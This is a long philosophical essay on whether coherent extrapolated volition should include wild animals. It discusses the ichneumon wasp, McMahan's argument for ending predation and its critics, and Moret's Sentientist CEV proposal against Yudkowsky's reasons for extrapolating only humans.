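Another worry is what a reformed wasp would recommend for the wasp she used to be. Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argued that the approach was unworkable, although he later defended part of its rationale against Enoch. One objection was that an idealised person might see her limited original as we might see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that the original would be better off dead. A wasp with human sympathies would very likely be horrified by an ordinary wasp's life. If the AI treated her advice as the ordinary wasp's own volition, it could wipe out the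 species.

### A wasp with no single answer

The AI might also try to avoid choosing a recipe by letting the wasp become more intelligent and reflective by every route it could think of, but the resulting wasps would probably want very different things. Sobel's other objections from 1994 explain why this is a problem even for people. Someone who has had many first kisses cannot find out what a different first kiss would have been like, because the earlier ones have changed her. She might forget each life before trying the next, but the self who finally remembers them all may judge them differently from the selves who lived them. Versions of a person from different times may also give conflicting advice, with no obvious way to decide between them.

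One reply is to let a creature's many possible versions bargain and vote, like a parliament. This could produce a usable answer for a person, whose possible selves have much in common. For wasps, the answer would depend on who chose the parliament's members, which brings back the extrapolator's own preferences.

Sobel also argued, in a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, that the limitations full information removes help shape people's capacity to value things as they do. A female wasp's capacity to value things consists almost entirely of such limitations. She values hosts by responding to a few smells and textures, and a mind that could compare thousands of lives would have to value things in some other way.

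In Yudkowsky's terms, spread grows with distance. Extrapolating the wasp a little gives a clear answer about hosts, but extrapolating her further gives many answers, none with a better claim to be hers. There is some hope that extrapolating people further will bring agreement, but a wasp extrapolated that far would no longer be the same wasp. If an AI stopped where the answers began to diverge, it would have only a better-informed female still looking for caterpillars.

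### People also start with ugly desires

One could reply that humans are not a promising starting point either. People are cruel, and natural selection shaped them too, yet CEV proposes to extrapolate them into something better. If Fred can start out wanting to murder Steve and end up horrified by that wish, perhaps the wasp could also be extrapolated into something better and would only have to change more.

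Yudkowsky's answer depends on a distinction between *human*, what people are, and *humane*, what people, being human, wish they were. He imagines someone who complains that everybody else is a rotten bastard, and asks what the complainer is comparing them with. The idea of somebody nicer came from a human brain, so an extrapolation has something to find in people. As far as a wasp's behaviour shows, if she wished to be a better wasp, she would wish to be better at finding caterpillars.

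This difference lies in what the two minds contain, and it does not guarantee that the procedure works for people. Yudkowsky admits that he has only intuition to support his belief that most people want to be better. He takes seriously the possibility that just 20% of people would turn out nice when extrapolated, and that the rest would vote for rules that let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them. A person with no wish to be better would be in much the same position as the wasp, despite being human.

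Infants and people with brain damage are harder cases. Yudkowsky would let others have a say in what an infant becomes, and he suggests that humanity might define a range of acceptable starting minds and require any mind outside it to grow until it falls inside. He worries about this, though, and imagines a later civilisation asking what right anyone had to judge. Others can help an infant along its own course of growth, but a person whose brain damage dates from birth may have no such course. The case for directing that person's growth then rests on what other people want for them. If people cared about wasps in that way, they could make the same case for directing a wasp's growth, but the resulting volition would still be the people's rather than the wasp's.

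Arbital describes a different remedy in case most of humanity turns out to be selfish. If the first result is too horrible for the people who contributed to the project, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out the parts of any mind that would act without concern for others if it had unchecked power. People who lose influence this way have little reason to complain, since they would have done the same to everyone else. Applied to animals, this rule would remove the ichneumon, but also the caterpillar, which doesn't care about the wasp's welfare, and the gazelle, which doesn't care about the lion's. Almost all the minds left in the extrapolation base would be human, and the caterpillar would again depend on the humans who happened to care about caterpillars.

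## McMahan's argument for ending predation and the case for leaving wild animals alone

If an AI extrapolated only human volition, the caterpillar and the gazelle would get whatever the people who care about them would want for them, and those people disagree. Some philosophers think people should end predation if they ever learn to do it safely. Others think people should stop harming wild animals and otherwise leave them alone. Both groups know how lions kill, so their dispute gives some idea of how close to agreement people would come if they knew more.

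### The argument from suffering

The philosopher Jeff McMahan has made the case for ending predation most directly. In *The Meat Eaters*, a New York Times essay, McMahan (2010) imagined two ways of doing it. People might let carnivorous species die out gradually and replace them with plant-eating ones, or genetically alter carnivores so that their descendants would eat plants. Most of the readers who commented were critical, often indignantly. McMahan replied in a longer 2015 chapter, *The Moral Problem of Predation*.

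The argument runs as follows:

1. Suffering is bad for whoever experiences it, whatever the species.
2. Anyone who can prevent suffering has a reason to do so, whatever causes it.
3. Predation causes an enormous amount of suffering, and it deprives prey of the good experiences they would have had.
4. There is therefore a moral reason to reduce or end predation, as long as doing so does not cause more harm than it prevents.

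McMahan claims only that there is a reason to end predation, not a duty, and that other considerations could outweigh it. He limits the argument to prey that can suffer and whose lives are worth living. He also thinks that people have a stronger reason not to cause suffering than to prevent it, so their first task is to stop tormenting and killing animals, above all in factory farms.

Opponents mostly dispute the claim that the cause of the suffering does not matter. Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who thinks justice extends to animals, defends the claim by observing that a painful death is as bad for a gazelle when a tiger inflicts it as when a person does. Someone could accept this and still hold that the gazelle's pain gives people a reason to act only when people are responsible for it. But that would imply that a passer-by has no reason to help a stranger hurt in a rockfall, which few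 people believe.

The strength of the reason to end predation depends on how much prey suffer. Browning and Veit think shock may dull the pain of being killed, but McMahan finds evidence on both sides. Soldiers sometimes notice a serious wound only after the fighting stops, while some people who survived an animal attack remember agony and terror. He expects that some prey go numb but a high proportion suffer greatly, and he adds that a killing can last 15 minutes or more.

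One could also weigh the predator's pleasure against the prey's pain. McMahan answers that a single meal for a predator deprives its victim of many meals, which the victim might have enjoyed as much. This comparison leaves out the predator's own life, which depends on such meals, but a lion must kill many animals to reach old age.

The argument already applies to some decisions. Only several hundred Siberian tigers remain, and their region has long since adjusted to having so few. People could restore the tigers to much of their old range or let them die out. McMahan thinks the suffering of their prey counts in favour of letting them die out, unless another predator would take their place. Many people who accept his premises will find this conclusion harder to accept than a claim about lions in the distant future.

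### Whether anyone could end predation safely

McMahan concedes that it would be unwise to try to end predation now. Without predators, herbivores might starve, as herds did at the Oostvaardersplassen. But he expects the science of ecology to improve. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and events soon proved him wrong. Some island ecosystems have also flourished for long periods without any animal preying on conscious ones, and sterilisation could replace wolves in limiting herbivore numbers. McMahan argues that if it would be good to end predation once people could do it safely, they have a reason now to hasten the research.

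Delon and Purves, in *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable* (2018), agree that people should prevent suffering in the wild if they can do so without risking ecological disaster. But they deny that anyone is in a position to know, now or for the foreseeable future, that an intervention is free of that risk.

They examine two plans, the first from the philosopher Kyle Johannsen. Many small animals have large numbers of young, most of which die early. In a study of wall lizards that Johannsen cites, only 48 of 194 young reached sexual maturity. He suggests using gene drives, the tool that Colossal Biosciences proposed against the screwworm, to make such species have fewer young. The second plan is from David Pearce, who wants to use technology to abolish suffering. He would edit predators so that they lost the urge to hunt, and feed them cultured meat or change their bodies so that they could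 live on plants.

Delon and Purves describe how Johannsen's plan could go wrong. A species that has many young can recover from a disaster that kills most of them. If an edit reduces its litters without making each animal hardier, a disease or the loss of its habitat may wipe it out. Smaller litters would also leave its predators hungry. Johannsen would breed plants that carnivores can eat, but someone would also have to make the carnivores want the plants and stop them from hunting, since even well-fed cats hunt. The new crop might crowd out native plants, and the former predators might compete with their former prey for food.

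Gene drives work only in species that reproduce sexually, and in long-lived species an edit might take decades or centuries to spread. A second drive could overwrite a mistaken edit, but it might not undo the mistake's effects on other species.

Delon and Purves also rely on *resilience*, the amount of disturbance an ecosystem can absorb before it shifts into a different state. Resilience depends partly on several species doing the same job, so that one can replace another. When a wolf stops hunting, fewer animals do its job. A shift might be good or bad for the ecosystem's animals, and no existing model can predict which.

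If people cannot tell whether an intervention would reduce suffering or add to it, that removes the reason to intervene, but it does not yet give them a reason to refrain. Delon and Purves base a reason to refrain partly on the moral difference between doing harm and allowing it. An intervention would cause some animals to die painfully, and whoever carried it out would have done that harm, whereas people who leave lions alone only allow the harm that lions do. If this difference matters, an intervention has to prevent much more harm than it causes.

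The economist Tyler Cowen anticipated this kind of worry, pointing out that people already disrupt nature constantly, with no idea of the results and little concern about them. Delon and Purves answer that the fact that people already act in ignorance does not justify doing more of it. Cowen's example is the European wolf, whose elimination he thinks clearly reduced suffering without an ecological disaster. Delon and Purves say nobody knows whether total suffering went up or down.

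### Smaller steps and better models

Delon and Purves do not oppose freeing a deer from a fence, or small trials that managers can adjust as they learn. They want models that predict how an intervention would affect animals' well-being as well as the ecosystem. They admit they are tempted to think that more research will not help much, because the problem is global and no collection of local trials would address it without running into the same uncertainty.

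Later defenders of intervention have mostly tried to reduce the risk. Johannsen (2022) proposes gene edits that act as painkillers for the infants of fast-breeding species. This avoids part of Delon and Purves's objection, since the same number of animals might be born and eaten while fewer of them suffered. The edits would have to wear off with age, because an adult that feels no pain does not protect its injuries. Johannsen also thinks people should be less averse to risk, but he opposes deliberately destroying habitats to prevent miserable lives. He recommends building support for familiar kinds of help before advocating radical ones.

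*Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (*Journal of Applied Philosophy*, 2026) replies to Delon and Purves with a precautionary approach. In Faunalytics' summary, people would estimate a measure's expected welfare benefit, subtract a penalty for disturbing the ecosystem, and apply a stricter standard to irreversible changes. This procedure for deciding under uncertainty still needs welfare estimates, which Delon and Purves doubt anyone can make for the large measures that would matter most.

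### What a superintelligent AI could remove from the dispute

Much of this uncertainty comes from the limits of human science. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that limits on observation and computation force modellers to trade off precision, generality and realism. An ecologist who has an accurate model of one lake therefore needs a new model for the next. A superintelligent AI could presumably model every lake separately. It could also test a drug or a genetic edit far more thoroughly than people can, and catch animals without terrifying them.

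An AI could not remove all uncertainty about how ecosystems will develop. Delon and Purves point out that some ecosystems can develop in several ways from the same state, so even perfect knowledge of the present may give only probabilities. They also regard future human decisions as undetermined, not merely unknown, and those decisions will affect the climate and the land. But a powerful enough AI would not need to predict everything, because it could watch an ecosystem continuously and correct problems as they arose.

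Constant correction by an AI would make ending predation safer, but the more closely the AI managed the savanna, the less would remain of what many opponents want to protect. *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering and its potential implications* (Sandler and Palmer, 2025) collects critics' arguments for conservationists. These critics say that an ecosystem engineered for its animals' welfare would hardly be an ecosystem, and would be more like a huge zoo that limits contact between species.

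Wild Animal Initiative, which supports scientific research on wild animals' welfare, expects that AI systems more capable than the most highly trained people would first speed up theory, modelling and the analysis of video and sound recordings in its field. Experiments would lag behind because someone would still have to do tasks such as collecting animals' blood. Nobody yet knows how far the vast majority of wild species are sentient, or how to measure their welfare if they are. Even an AI that could reason extremely well would lack these data until people or robots collected them.

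The organisation also expects a disagreement over values to become urgent. Conservationists and animal rights advocates generally think wild animals are best left alone, with certain exceptions. This causes little trouble now, because few interventions are ready and all sides can support the same research. If many interventions became possible within a few years, people would have to decide whether they wanted them.

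### Species valued for their own sake

One reason not to end predation is that it would mean losing lions, tigers and wolves. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin observed that people tend to treat species as sacred. They think it important that existing species survive, but see no need to create new ones. McMahan calls this value of species impersonal, and it is much the same as the intrinsic value some people see in the screwworm.

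McMahan first attacks the idea that a species is irreplaceable. Countless species have died out and countless others have arisen. If no new species could make up for a lost one, the world would have been better if the earliest species had all survived, even if most later ones, perhaps including humans, had never existed. Few people would accept this, so a new species can apparently compensate for the loss of an old one. A defender of the tiger could reply that this argument concerns extinctions nobody chose. Dworkin's formulation in the 2010 essay is that a species should not "be extinguished by us", and a person may think it wrong to burn a library without wishing that no book had ever been lost.

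McMahan also doubts that a species can have special value. Biologists disagree about how to define a species, and populations can blend into one another. The usual test is whether animals can breed together, and he sees no reason why donkeys should have a value as a group that mules lack. This argument seems weaker, since languages also blend into one another and people can still reasonably mourn the loss of one.

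In his main reply, McMahan grants that species have impersonal value but questions how much. He imagines a rare carnivore that eats only the people of one remote area. Its disappearance would not disturb the ecosystem, and nobody is proposing to keep it in captivity. Hardly anyone would say that those people should go on being eaten to preserve the species. McMahan argues that if human lives can outweigh the value of a species, then in principle a vast amount of animal suffering can too. It is also more certain that suffering is bad than that the loss of a species is, and people have a rough idea of how to compare amounts of suffering, while nobody knows how much the survival of a species is worth.

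An opponent can accept all this about the man-eater and still deny that animal suffering counts in the same way. McMahan replies that if it counts for less because animals lack self-consciousness or rationality, the same reason would apply to an orphaned infant with a condition that prevents its mind from ever developing and will kill it within months. Most people would be reluctant to say that this infant's pain matters less. McMahan concedes, however, that suffering often does more lasting damage to a person than to an animal.

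Turning carnivores into plant-eaters might keep more of what people value than letting them die out. In *Nature Without Suffering*, Bruers and colleagues (2024) call this herbivorisation and think that, of the ways to end predation, it is the most likely to preserve biodiversity and win democratic support. They would use fertility control to relieve the extra pressure on vegetation. McMahan remarks that such a radical change might amount to extinction. The same problem arose with the ichneumon wasp given human compassion. Even if a grass-eating lion still looked like a lion, that would not show that lions had agreed to the change.

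### Whether people owe wild animals help

Clare Palmer, who belonged to the group that considered the screwworm's extinction, has argued that what people owe an animal depends on their relationship with it. They owe care to pets, farm animals and other animals they have directly affected. They owe other wild animals much less, mainly not to harm them. Similarly, parents must feed their own children and must not hurt anyone else's, but they need not feed every child. On this view, a lion's attack on a gazelle is bad for the gazelle, but people are not obliged to stop it.

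Defenders of intervention reply with the case of a hiker who finds an injured stranger. Most people think the hiker should help, although the two have no relationship and the hiker did not cause the injury. Suppose the hiker instead finds a tortoise that is stuck on its back and will die. Helping it is easier than helping the stranger. Anyone who thinks the hiker has a duty to help the stranger but not the tortoise needs a reason beyond the fact that the tortoise is not human.

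Faria (2022), in *Moral Considerability*, adds a principle of equal consideration, which holds that two sufferings of the same intensity and length give equally strong reasons to act, whatever the species. This does not refute Palmer, who can agree that equal pains are equally bad and still say that duties depend on more than how bad things are, just as people think they owe more to their own children than to others. She can also allow that helping the tortoise is kind, or even a weak duty, without accepting a duty to reorganise the savanna.

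Greater power would remove the burden of helping wild animals, but Palmer's objection never depended on that burden. Greater power might, however, change people's relationship with these animals. People have already altered the lives of many of them through climate change and habitat destruction. Sebo (2021), in *Wild Animal Ethics*, argues that philosophers who judge actions only by their results and those who do not should both support reducing the wild animal suffering that humans cause, provided that people can do it respectfully and effectively. An AI that regulated the climate and managed the land would affect nearly every wild animal on earth. If being responsible for an animal's situation creates duties towards it, the people who built the AI would probably have duties towards the gazelle.

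### Wild animals as sovereign communities

The animal rights philosopher Tom Regan wrote that people's main duty towards wild animals is to "let them be", because the animals are generally competent to get on with their lives. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka developed a political version of this view. They regard wild animals as sovereign communities, much like independent nations. As Sandler and Palmer report the view, humans have no political justification for entering these communities and reorganising them to improve welfare, because this would undermine their autonomy. Similarly, annexing a country would wrong its people even if the new rulers governed it well.

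McMahan thinks the claim about competence is true of species but not of the animals in them. Prey species survive predation, but in some of them only about 1% of the young live to adulthood, and the others would do much better with protection. He accepts that outsiders should usually let a people settle its own disputes, but not when one group within the same borders is exterminating another, as in Rwanda in 1994. He considers predation the nearest equivalent to this among animals.

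He admits that the comparison is imperfect, and prey are, if anything, in a more hopeless position than human victims. The comparison also fails for predators, because a wolf that stops killing starves unless somebody feeds it, whereas the killers in Rwanda could have stopped and gone on living. Outsiders could also have left Rwanda once the killing was over, but whoever ends predation with fertility control and manufactured meat has to stay for good.

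Oscar Horta, a philosopher who argues for helping animals in the wild, doubts that wild animals form the required kind of community. Most die soon after birth, and most do not live in anything like a political community. He compares their situation to a humanitarian catastrophe or a failed state, where respect for sovereignty is no longer a reason to stay out.

Nussbaum rejects the premise that wild animals live beyond human politics. In her 2023 position, as Sandler and Palmer describe it, no wilderness is left in the relevant sense because human power now dominates everywhere, and even a nature reserve lasts only as long as people allow it to. She holds that every sentient animal is entitled to a decent chance to flourish in accordance with its form of life, including food and medical care where possible, and protection from predators. She is interested in feeding predators synthetic meat,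 though she thinks changes should come gradually.

Her position is more sympathetic to the lion than McMahan's, because she thinks a lion is also entitled to flourish. But if hunting is part of a lion's form of life, protecting the gazelle deprives the lion of something she thinks it is owed as a matter of justice. Synthetic meat solves this only if a lion needs to eat, but not to kill, in order to flourish. The evidence from well-fed cats did not settle whether that is true.

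An AI could settle some of this by finding out how many young animals die, how long they suffer, and which species have something resembling a community. But it could not learn by observation whether a community of animals has a right to govern itself. The objection that intervening would be a form of empire becomes stronger if the AI has more power, because it rests on a fear of rulers who can do as they like.

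### The value of wild nature

Some opponents of intervention value predation itself, or at least a natural world that includes it. The environmental philosophers Holmes Rolston and Ned Hettinger have argued that anyone who truly appreciates nature must affirm predation and the suffering it causes. Delon and Purves report similar views among environmentalists who think human interference necessarily undermines the value of wild places and species. On such views, replacing wild lions with genetically edited ones in a managed savanna would be a loss even if every animal there were better off.

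Critics of McMahan's 2010 essay made a cruder version of this point. Paul Falkowski, an ecologist at McMahan's university, told him that his values were "not the values of nature". McMahan replied that nature has no values. Ecology can predict what an intervention will do, but it cannot show whether the result is good. This reply does not apply to Rolston and Hettinger, because they do not claim that ecology proves anything about value. They hold that people who understand the wild should value it.

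McMahan's answer to them is again about weight. He imagines a man who moves all the sentient animals from a remote island to a place where they and their descendants do equally well. Without them, the island's ecosystem collapses, leaving little but rudimentary life. Nobody will ever visit, so no one misses it. Even if this is a loss, it seems a small one. A government that could either restore the island or spare thousands of patients brief but intense pain would do better to spare the patients.

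The example shows that an unseen ecosystem does not have overriding value. It is weaker evidence about the Serengeti, which millions of people know and care about and where the animals whose way of life is in question live. Dividing one's concern between patients and an island is also different from rebuilding every wild place on earth.

Walker, in *Born to Be Wild*, asks people who oppose intervention for the sake of wildness whether wildness always takes priority over suffering, and argues that they cannot easily accept either answer. If it does, no amount of agony could justify even a minor interference. If it does not, enough suffering outweighs it, and there is a great deal of suffering in the wild. Many people would probably say that wildness can be outweighed, and then argue about how much wildness and suffering are at stake. They could also object to some measures and not others,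 since vaccinating animals on farmland or in a city park takes away very little wildness.

Sandler and Palmer argue against the other side that if wild lives are mostly bad, nobody can improve them, and welfare comes before everything else, then the collapse in the number of wild vertebrates over the past 50 years looks like good news. One can reject this conclusion by opposing habitat destruction, as Johannsen does, or by denying that most wild lives are bad, as Browning and Veit do.

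A superintelligent AI might find out which of them was right about wild lives. But it would not learn from this how much a free-running river or an unmanaged herd is worth, and its power to manage everything would threaten what these opponents value.

### What extrapolated people might want

An AI that extrapolated only human volition would still have to deal with predation, because letting lions hunt is also an outcome people can want or object to. The dispute over predation suggests which parts of human disagreement extrapolation would remove.

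Extrapolation would remove mistakes about how animals live and what interventions do. It might also correct people's failure to grasp large numbers. Delon and Purves cite the writer Brian Tomasik's rough estimates of 60 billion wild land birds, 100 billion land mammals and 10 trillion fish. They add that people's concern hardly grows as the number of victims rises, and sometimes shrinks. Someone who could grasp what 100 billion mammals means might take wild suffering more seriously.

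McMahan expects argument to move people further. He thinks self-interest, religious dogma and prejudice contaminate ordinary beliefs about animals, as they contaminated slave-owners' beliefs about slavery. He notes that in societies where people have debated eating meat, the arguments against it have raised the share of vegetarians and vegans from negligible to substantial in a few decades. This is some reason to think people would move towards his side if they thought longer. But opponents can say sympathy for prey needs correcting too, because people feel for the animal that is running away and forget the one that is starving.

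Ordinary opinion is also muddled in Yudkowsky's sense. McMahan describes a video in which a herd of water buffalo saves a calf from lions. Viewers side with the buffalo and are relieved when they succeed, although they know the lions are not cruel and may go hungry. Yet most of them think it absurd to suggest that anyone should end predation. With longer thought, a viewer might extend the sympathy to all calves, or decide the relief was only a natural reaction to watching one calf in danger. McMahan's argument does not show which would happen, so the extrapolated volition could have considerable spread.

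Surveys of public attitudes provide little evidence about this choice. America's Wildlife Values, a large questionnaire project, distinguishes people who think wildlife should be used to benefit humans from *mutualists*, who see wild animals as fellow creatures or companions. Americans, particularly in cities, have been moving towards mutualism, according to Sandler and Palmer. But someone who sees both the wolf and the deer as companions might want to protect the deer or to leave both alone. In an Australian study, volunteers who cared for rescued marsupials spent an average of 5,300 Australian dollars a year and 31.6 hours a week on it. This doesn't settle the choice either, because rescuing a joey is compatible with every position in the debate, including Palmer's.

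Philosophers who have thought about predation for years may be a better guide than the public to what extrapolated people would say, and they remain divided. Palmer and McMahan seem to largely agree about what happens to a gazelle, but they disagree about whether a duty to help needs a relationship, and whether a species or a wild place has value that could outweigh pain. A much longer discussion might settle these questions, since no philosopher has had centuries to think about them or has seen a working savanna without predators, but nothing in the present debate shows the two sides converging.

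McMahan, Palmer and Sebo could all support reducing the harm that humans do to wild animals. Defenders of wildness might accept small measures where people have already transformed the land. Both are plausible candidates for coherence. Ending predation everywhere would not be one unless many of its opponents changed their minds, because they object strongly and have thought through their reasons.

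Dickens (2026), in *I used to think aligned ASI would be good*, says he has become less confident that artificial superintelligence that does what its makers intend would be good for animals. A decade earlier, he felt reasonably sure that a coherent extrapolation of human values would include concern for all sentient beings and would treat wild animal suffering as a big problem. He now thinks that AI developers are not working on anything like CEV. He gives an 80% chance that a deep solution such as CEV would be good for animals, against 50% for the currently popular methods, and arrives at 70% after weighting these by how likely he thinks each is to be used. He makes clear that these numbers are his own guesses. He expects cheap synthetic meat to resolve the conflict between animals' wish not to suffer and people's wish to eat meat. He thinks the conflict between people's preference for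 nature to exist and the suffering of wild animals is harder to resolve.

### Who can consent for a wild animal

Extrapolation bears more directly on the claim about sovereignty than on the others. People usually think a nation has a right to govern itself partly because its members would refuse foreign rule. If wild animals are to have a similar right on similar grounds, it matters whether they would refuse outside rule too, and extrapolated volition is an attempt to answer that sort of question.

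An informed gazelle or deer herd would probably welcome some outside help, such as other food for the lion or enough to eat in winter, but not yearly capture for injections. A lion might accept the free meat but object to losing the hunt. So the members of this supposed community would give different answers, and the community, like a species, has no mind and cannot give an answer of its own.

Donaldson and Kymlicka could reply that self-government matters even to people whom foreigners would rule better. But people who hold this view value independence in itself, and there is little sign that gazelles do, since they avoid people out of fear.

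Faria discusses a full-information account that also requires rational reflection, and she sees nothing in principle that prevents it from applying to both humans and animals. The examples of the lion and the wasp suggest that she is right about the information requirement. But someone else would have to do the gazelle's reflecting for it, and any opinion about independence would come from that reflection.

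Sandler and Palmer report the complaint that people who would redesign nature claim to know what wild animals want and to speak for them. The complaint is reasonable, but it applies equally to people who would leave the animals alone. Anyone who says that gazelles would rather face lions than be governed by humans is also claiming to know what gazelles want, and an AI that extrapolated only human volition could not check that claim against the gazelles' own volition.

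## Moret's proposal to extrapolate every sentient being

An AI could check a claim about what gazelles want by adding gazelles to the extrapolation base and extrapolating their volitions along with everyone else's. Yudkowsky considered including mammals and decided against it. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023), Adrià Moret, a philosopher in Barcelona, argues for including every being that can feel. He calls the result *Sentientist CEV*.

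### Yudkowsky's reasons for leaving mammals out

On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives three reasons against including mammals in the extrapolation base. One is that people could be wrong to think that mammals matter morally, and including them might make that mistake permanent. If the AI's builders leave mammals out and mammals do matter, people who knew more and had thought longer should realize this. Their extrapolated volitions could then have the AI protect mammals, or extrapolate them too.

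Yudkowsky takes this possibility seriously. According to a comment on *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you’re AI-pilled?*, a 2026 essay about animals and superintelligent AI, he thinks most animals feel nothing, because feeling requires a self, which requires the ability to represent oneself. The commenter adds that Yudkowsky admits every step of this argument is speculation.

Another reason is that people might regret letting extrapolated animals' wishes help decide the future, even if animals' welfare matters. Arbital's example is animals that want to be god-emperors. The 2026 essay's example is anglerfish, which might fill galaxies with female pheromones and then dissolve their own brains.

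The remaining reason is fairness between people, who differ in how much they care about animals. Yudkowsky would let each person's extrapolated volition use a limited amount of influence on whatever matters most to it, much as members of a parliament trade votes. Vegans could use theirs to protect animals. If the builders added animals to the base, vegans would get the same protection without using any of their influence. Yudkowsky sees no reason why builders who are trying to be fair should favour vegans in this way.

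He thinks fairness is especially important because his other two reasons would also justify the builders extrapolating only themselves. Including the rest of humanity could be a mistake, and other people's volitions might contain something horrible. But unlike nonhuman mammals, other people help the project, allow it to go ahead, or might get angry if the builders ignored them.

Yudkowsky includes small children and isolated tribes that have never heard of AI, because he thinks it would be jerkish to ignore powerless people who are alive now. They will also live in the future that the AI shapes, and their relatives might take offence if they were left out. Gazelles will live in that future too, and some people would take offence on their behalf. A commenter on the Arbital page also doubts that living humans are the obvious group to choose, and lists several other defensible groups, including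 every creature that an AI could plausibly extrapolate.

### Extrapolating only men

Moret answers that extrapolating only humans is like extrapolating only men, or only the chief executive of the laboratory that first built a superintelligent AI. If only men were extrapolated, women's interests would count only as far as the extrapolated men cared about them. Those men might want women to count equally, but they might not, and few people would accept that risk when the builders could simply include women. Moret thinks that relying on people to care about animals carries the same kind of risk.

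He thinks the risk is greater for animals. People tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them, and they already make enormous numbers of animals suffer in factory farms for the pleasure of eating them. Moret asks readers to imagine a world in which men had treated women that way. An AI that extrapolated only men's volition would be more dangerous for women in that world than in this one.

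The comparison is a good reply to Yudkowsky's argument that human volitions would correct the mistake of leaving animals out. Human volitions might do so, but the animals would be harmed if they did not. It is a weaker reply to his worry about what animals want. Men and women mostly want the same sorts of things, so including women would not make it much harder to find wishes that everyone shares, whereas including lions and gazelles adds wishes that oppose each other.

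When Moret posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed to another difference between women and animals. People cooperate with one another, and those an AI project left out could band together to stop it, so the builders have a practical reason to include them. The commenter argued that people do not cooperate with animals and only choose whether to treat them generously. Moret replied that on this view a laboratory that could get away with it ought to include only its own members. He finds that implausible, and points out that the practical reason does not cover children or severely disabled people either.

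The commenter also asked what would make animal suffering bad, other than people objecting to it after extrapolation. If they would object, ordinary CEV would already prevent it, and if they would not, Moret seems to be asking others to accept his own values. Moret answered that he had written for readers who already believe that animals matter, and that he takes no position on whether moral truths exist independently of what anyone wants. His argument will therefore not persuade someone who denies that animals matter in themselves, but for readers who think they do, the risk that extrapolated humans would disregard animals remains.

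### Suffering on an astronomical scale

Moret's main argument for including animals concerns *s-risks*, risks of suffering far greater than all the suffering that has existed on Earth. An AI that served only human wishes might cause such suffering without anyone intending it. People who love nature might have the AI bring wild animals to other planets. Spacecraft might accidentally carry microbes there, and their descendants could evolve into animals that can feel. Researchers might want detailed simulations of ecosystems, and the simulated animals could suffer too.

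Moret thinks animals and digital minds are more likely than excluded humans to be the victims. A wild population can go on breeding and suffering unsupervised, whereas people would try to escape, improve their lives or stop having children. People also find it harder to tell whether an animal is suffering than whether a human is. He accepts that such an outcome may be unlikely under ordinary CEV, but thinks it would be so bad that even a small chance is a very strong reason to include the possible victims.

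He also disputes the other two reasons. He argues that being unsure whether animals matter does not justify leaving them out, because some chance of harming a being is worse than none. This assumes that including a being by mistake does no harm, but if the AI gave influence to many creatures that felt nothing, the creatures that did feel would have less.

Moret bases his fairness argument on the democratic principle that everyone affected by a decision has a claim to a say in it. An earlier society that chose whom to include by what seemed normal at the time would have left out many powerless humans. He adds that if Yudkowsky thinks it important to keep animals out of the base, Yudkowsky must expect their inclusion to change what the AI does, so animals' interests cannot be equally safe whether or not the base includes them.

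### Who is in the base and how the AI models them

The goal of Sentientist CEV is to fulfil what all sentient beings, present and future, "would agree that they want" under ideal conditions. The extrapolation base includes any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, which Moret defines as being able to have good or bad experiences. Almost all animals qualify, and digital minds might too.

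Some beings would have more influence than others. In a passage he left out of the published paper but posted on LessWrong, Moret suggests multiplying the chance that a being is sentient by how strong its interest would be if it were. If the AI thinks an insect has a 10% chance of being sentient, and its interest in avoiding some injury would be half as strong as a deer's, the insect's interest counts for 5% of the deer's.

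The AI builds a detailed model of each mind and extrapolates the model, so a real lion would not become more intelligent. Moret argues that if this is possible for a human mind, it should be possible for a simpler one. He recognises that squirrels cannot reflect on their values, but answers that humans cannot work out their own extrapolated volitions either. In both cases, the procedure supplies the abilities that the being lacks. He admits that nobody has any idea what an extrapolated squirrel would want.

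Supplying a missing ability is different from improving an existing one because the procedure's designers have to choose what to add, as with the lion and the wasp. Moret expects the extrapolated models to be "more cooperative" as well as better informed. If the designers supply that cooperativeness, an ichneumon wasp's model would agree with the caterpillar's because of what they added, as in the case of the wasp given human compassion.

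The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has objected that CEV would in effect replace humanity with an enhanced version of itself. Moret replies that extrapolation changes only the models. If it favoured making animals more intelligent, the AI could do so slowly and let each animal keep its memories, its relationships and many of its old desires. People could approve each step, but animals could not, so Moret would instead require that the process never weaken an animal's control over its own life. These conditions might ensure that the same lion survived, but they do not show that the wishes extrapolated from its model are the lion's own. That remains doubtful even if the AI never alters the lion.

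### Beings that do not exist yet

Future beings are harder to include. Suppose a million animals and people exist now, and the AI tries to satisfy as many as possible of the beings that will exist after it acts. It could create a billion digital minds that want only to see a green light, then show them one. This would satisfy about 99.9% of the volitions in the base while ignoring the original million.

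Moret therefore has the AI act at each moment on the volitions of the beings that exist at that moment. New beings join the base once they exist, so a calf born at the Oostvaardersplassen would immediately have a say in how much hay there was. The volitions of existing beings decide whether to create a new one. Their extrapolated selves would know that any new being would gain influence over the AI, and Moret trusts them to refuse to create the billion minds.

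Moret's trust in the existing volitions seems reasonable for the billion minds, because every present being would lose by creating them. It is less clear that opposed species would behave as well, because the rule could give them something more to disagree about. A deer that knew the rule would have another reason to want few screwworms, since each new fly would gain some influence. A fly's model, if it cared about flies at all, would have the same reason to want many.

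### Predators and the victims' wish not to suffer

Moret considers the objection that predators might give the AI violent goals. He replies that any victims would also be in the extrapolation base. If lions' wants somehow led the AI towards astronomical suffering, each victim would want almost nothing except for it to stop. The wish to be free of intense, unbearable suffering is probably the strongest a being can have, and an astronomical number of beings would have it. Under ordinary CEV, the victims would have to rely on people who cared about them. Moret concludes that the risk from predators is negligible, and much smaller than the risk of leaving animals out.

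This is persuasive as an argument about catastrophes. It also fits Yudkowsky's optional rule that ruling out a narrow range of futures takes relatively little agreement. Even lions might not object, since they want meals and would gain nothing from gazelles suffering across a galaxy.

Moret compares the wishes on each side and finds that the victims' wishes are stronger and more numerous. This does not show that a lion and a gazelle would agree about a hunt, because the lion still wants to hunt even when the victims' wishes outweigh its own. Yudkowsky's coherence requires strong agreement without strong disagreement to counter it, and Moret also defines Sentientist CEV in terms of what beings would agree on.

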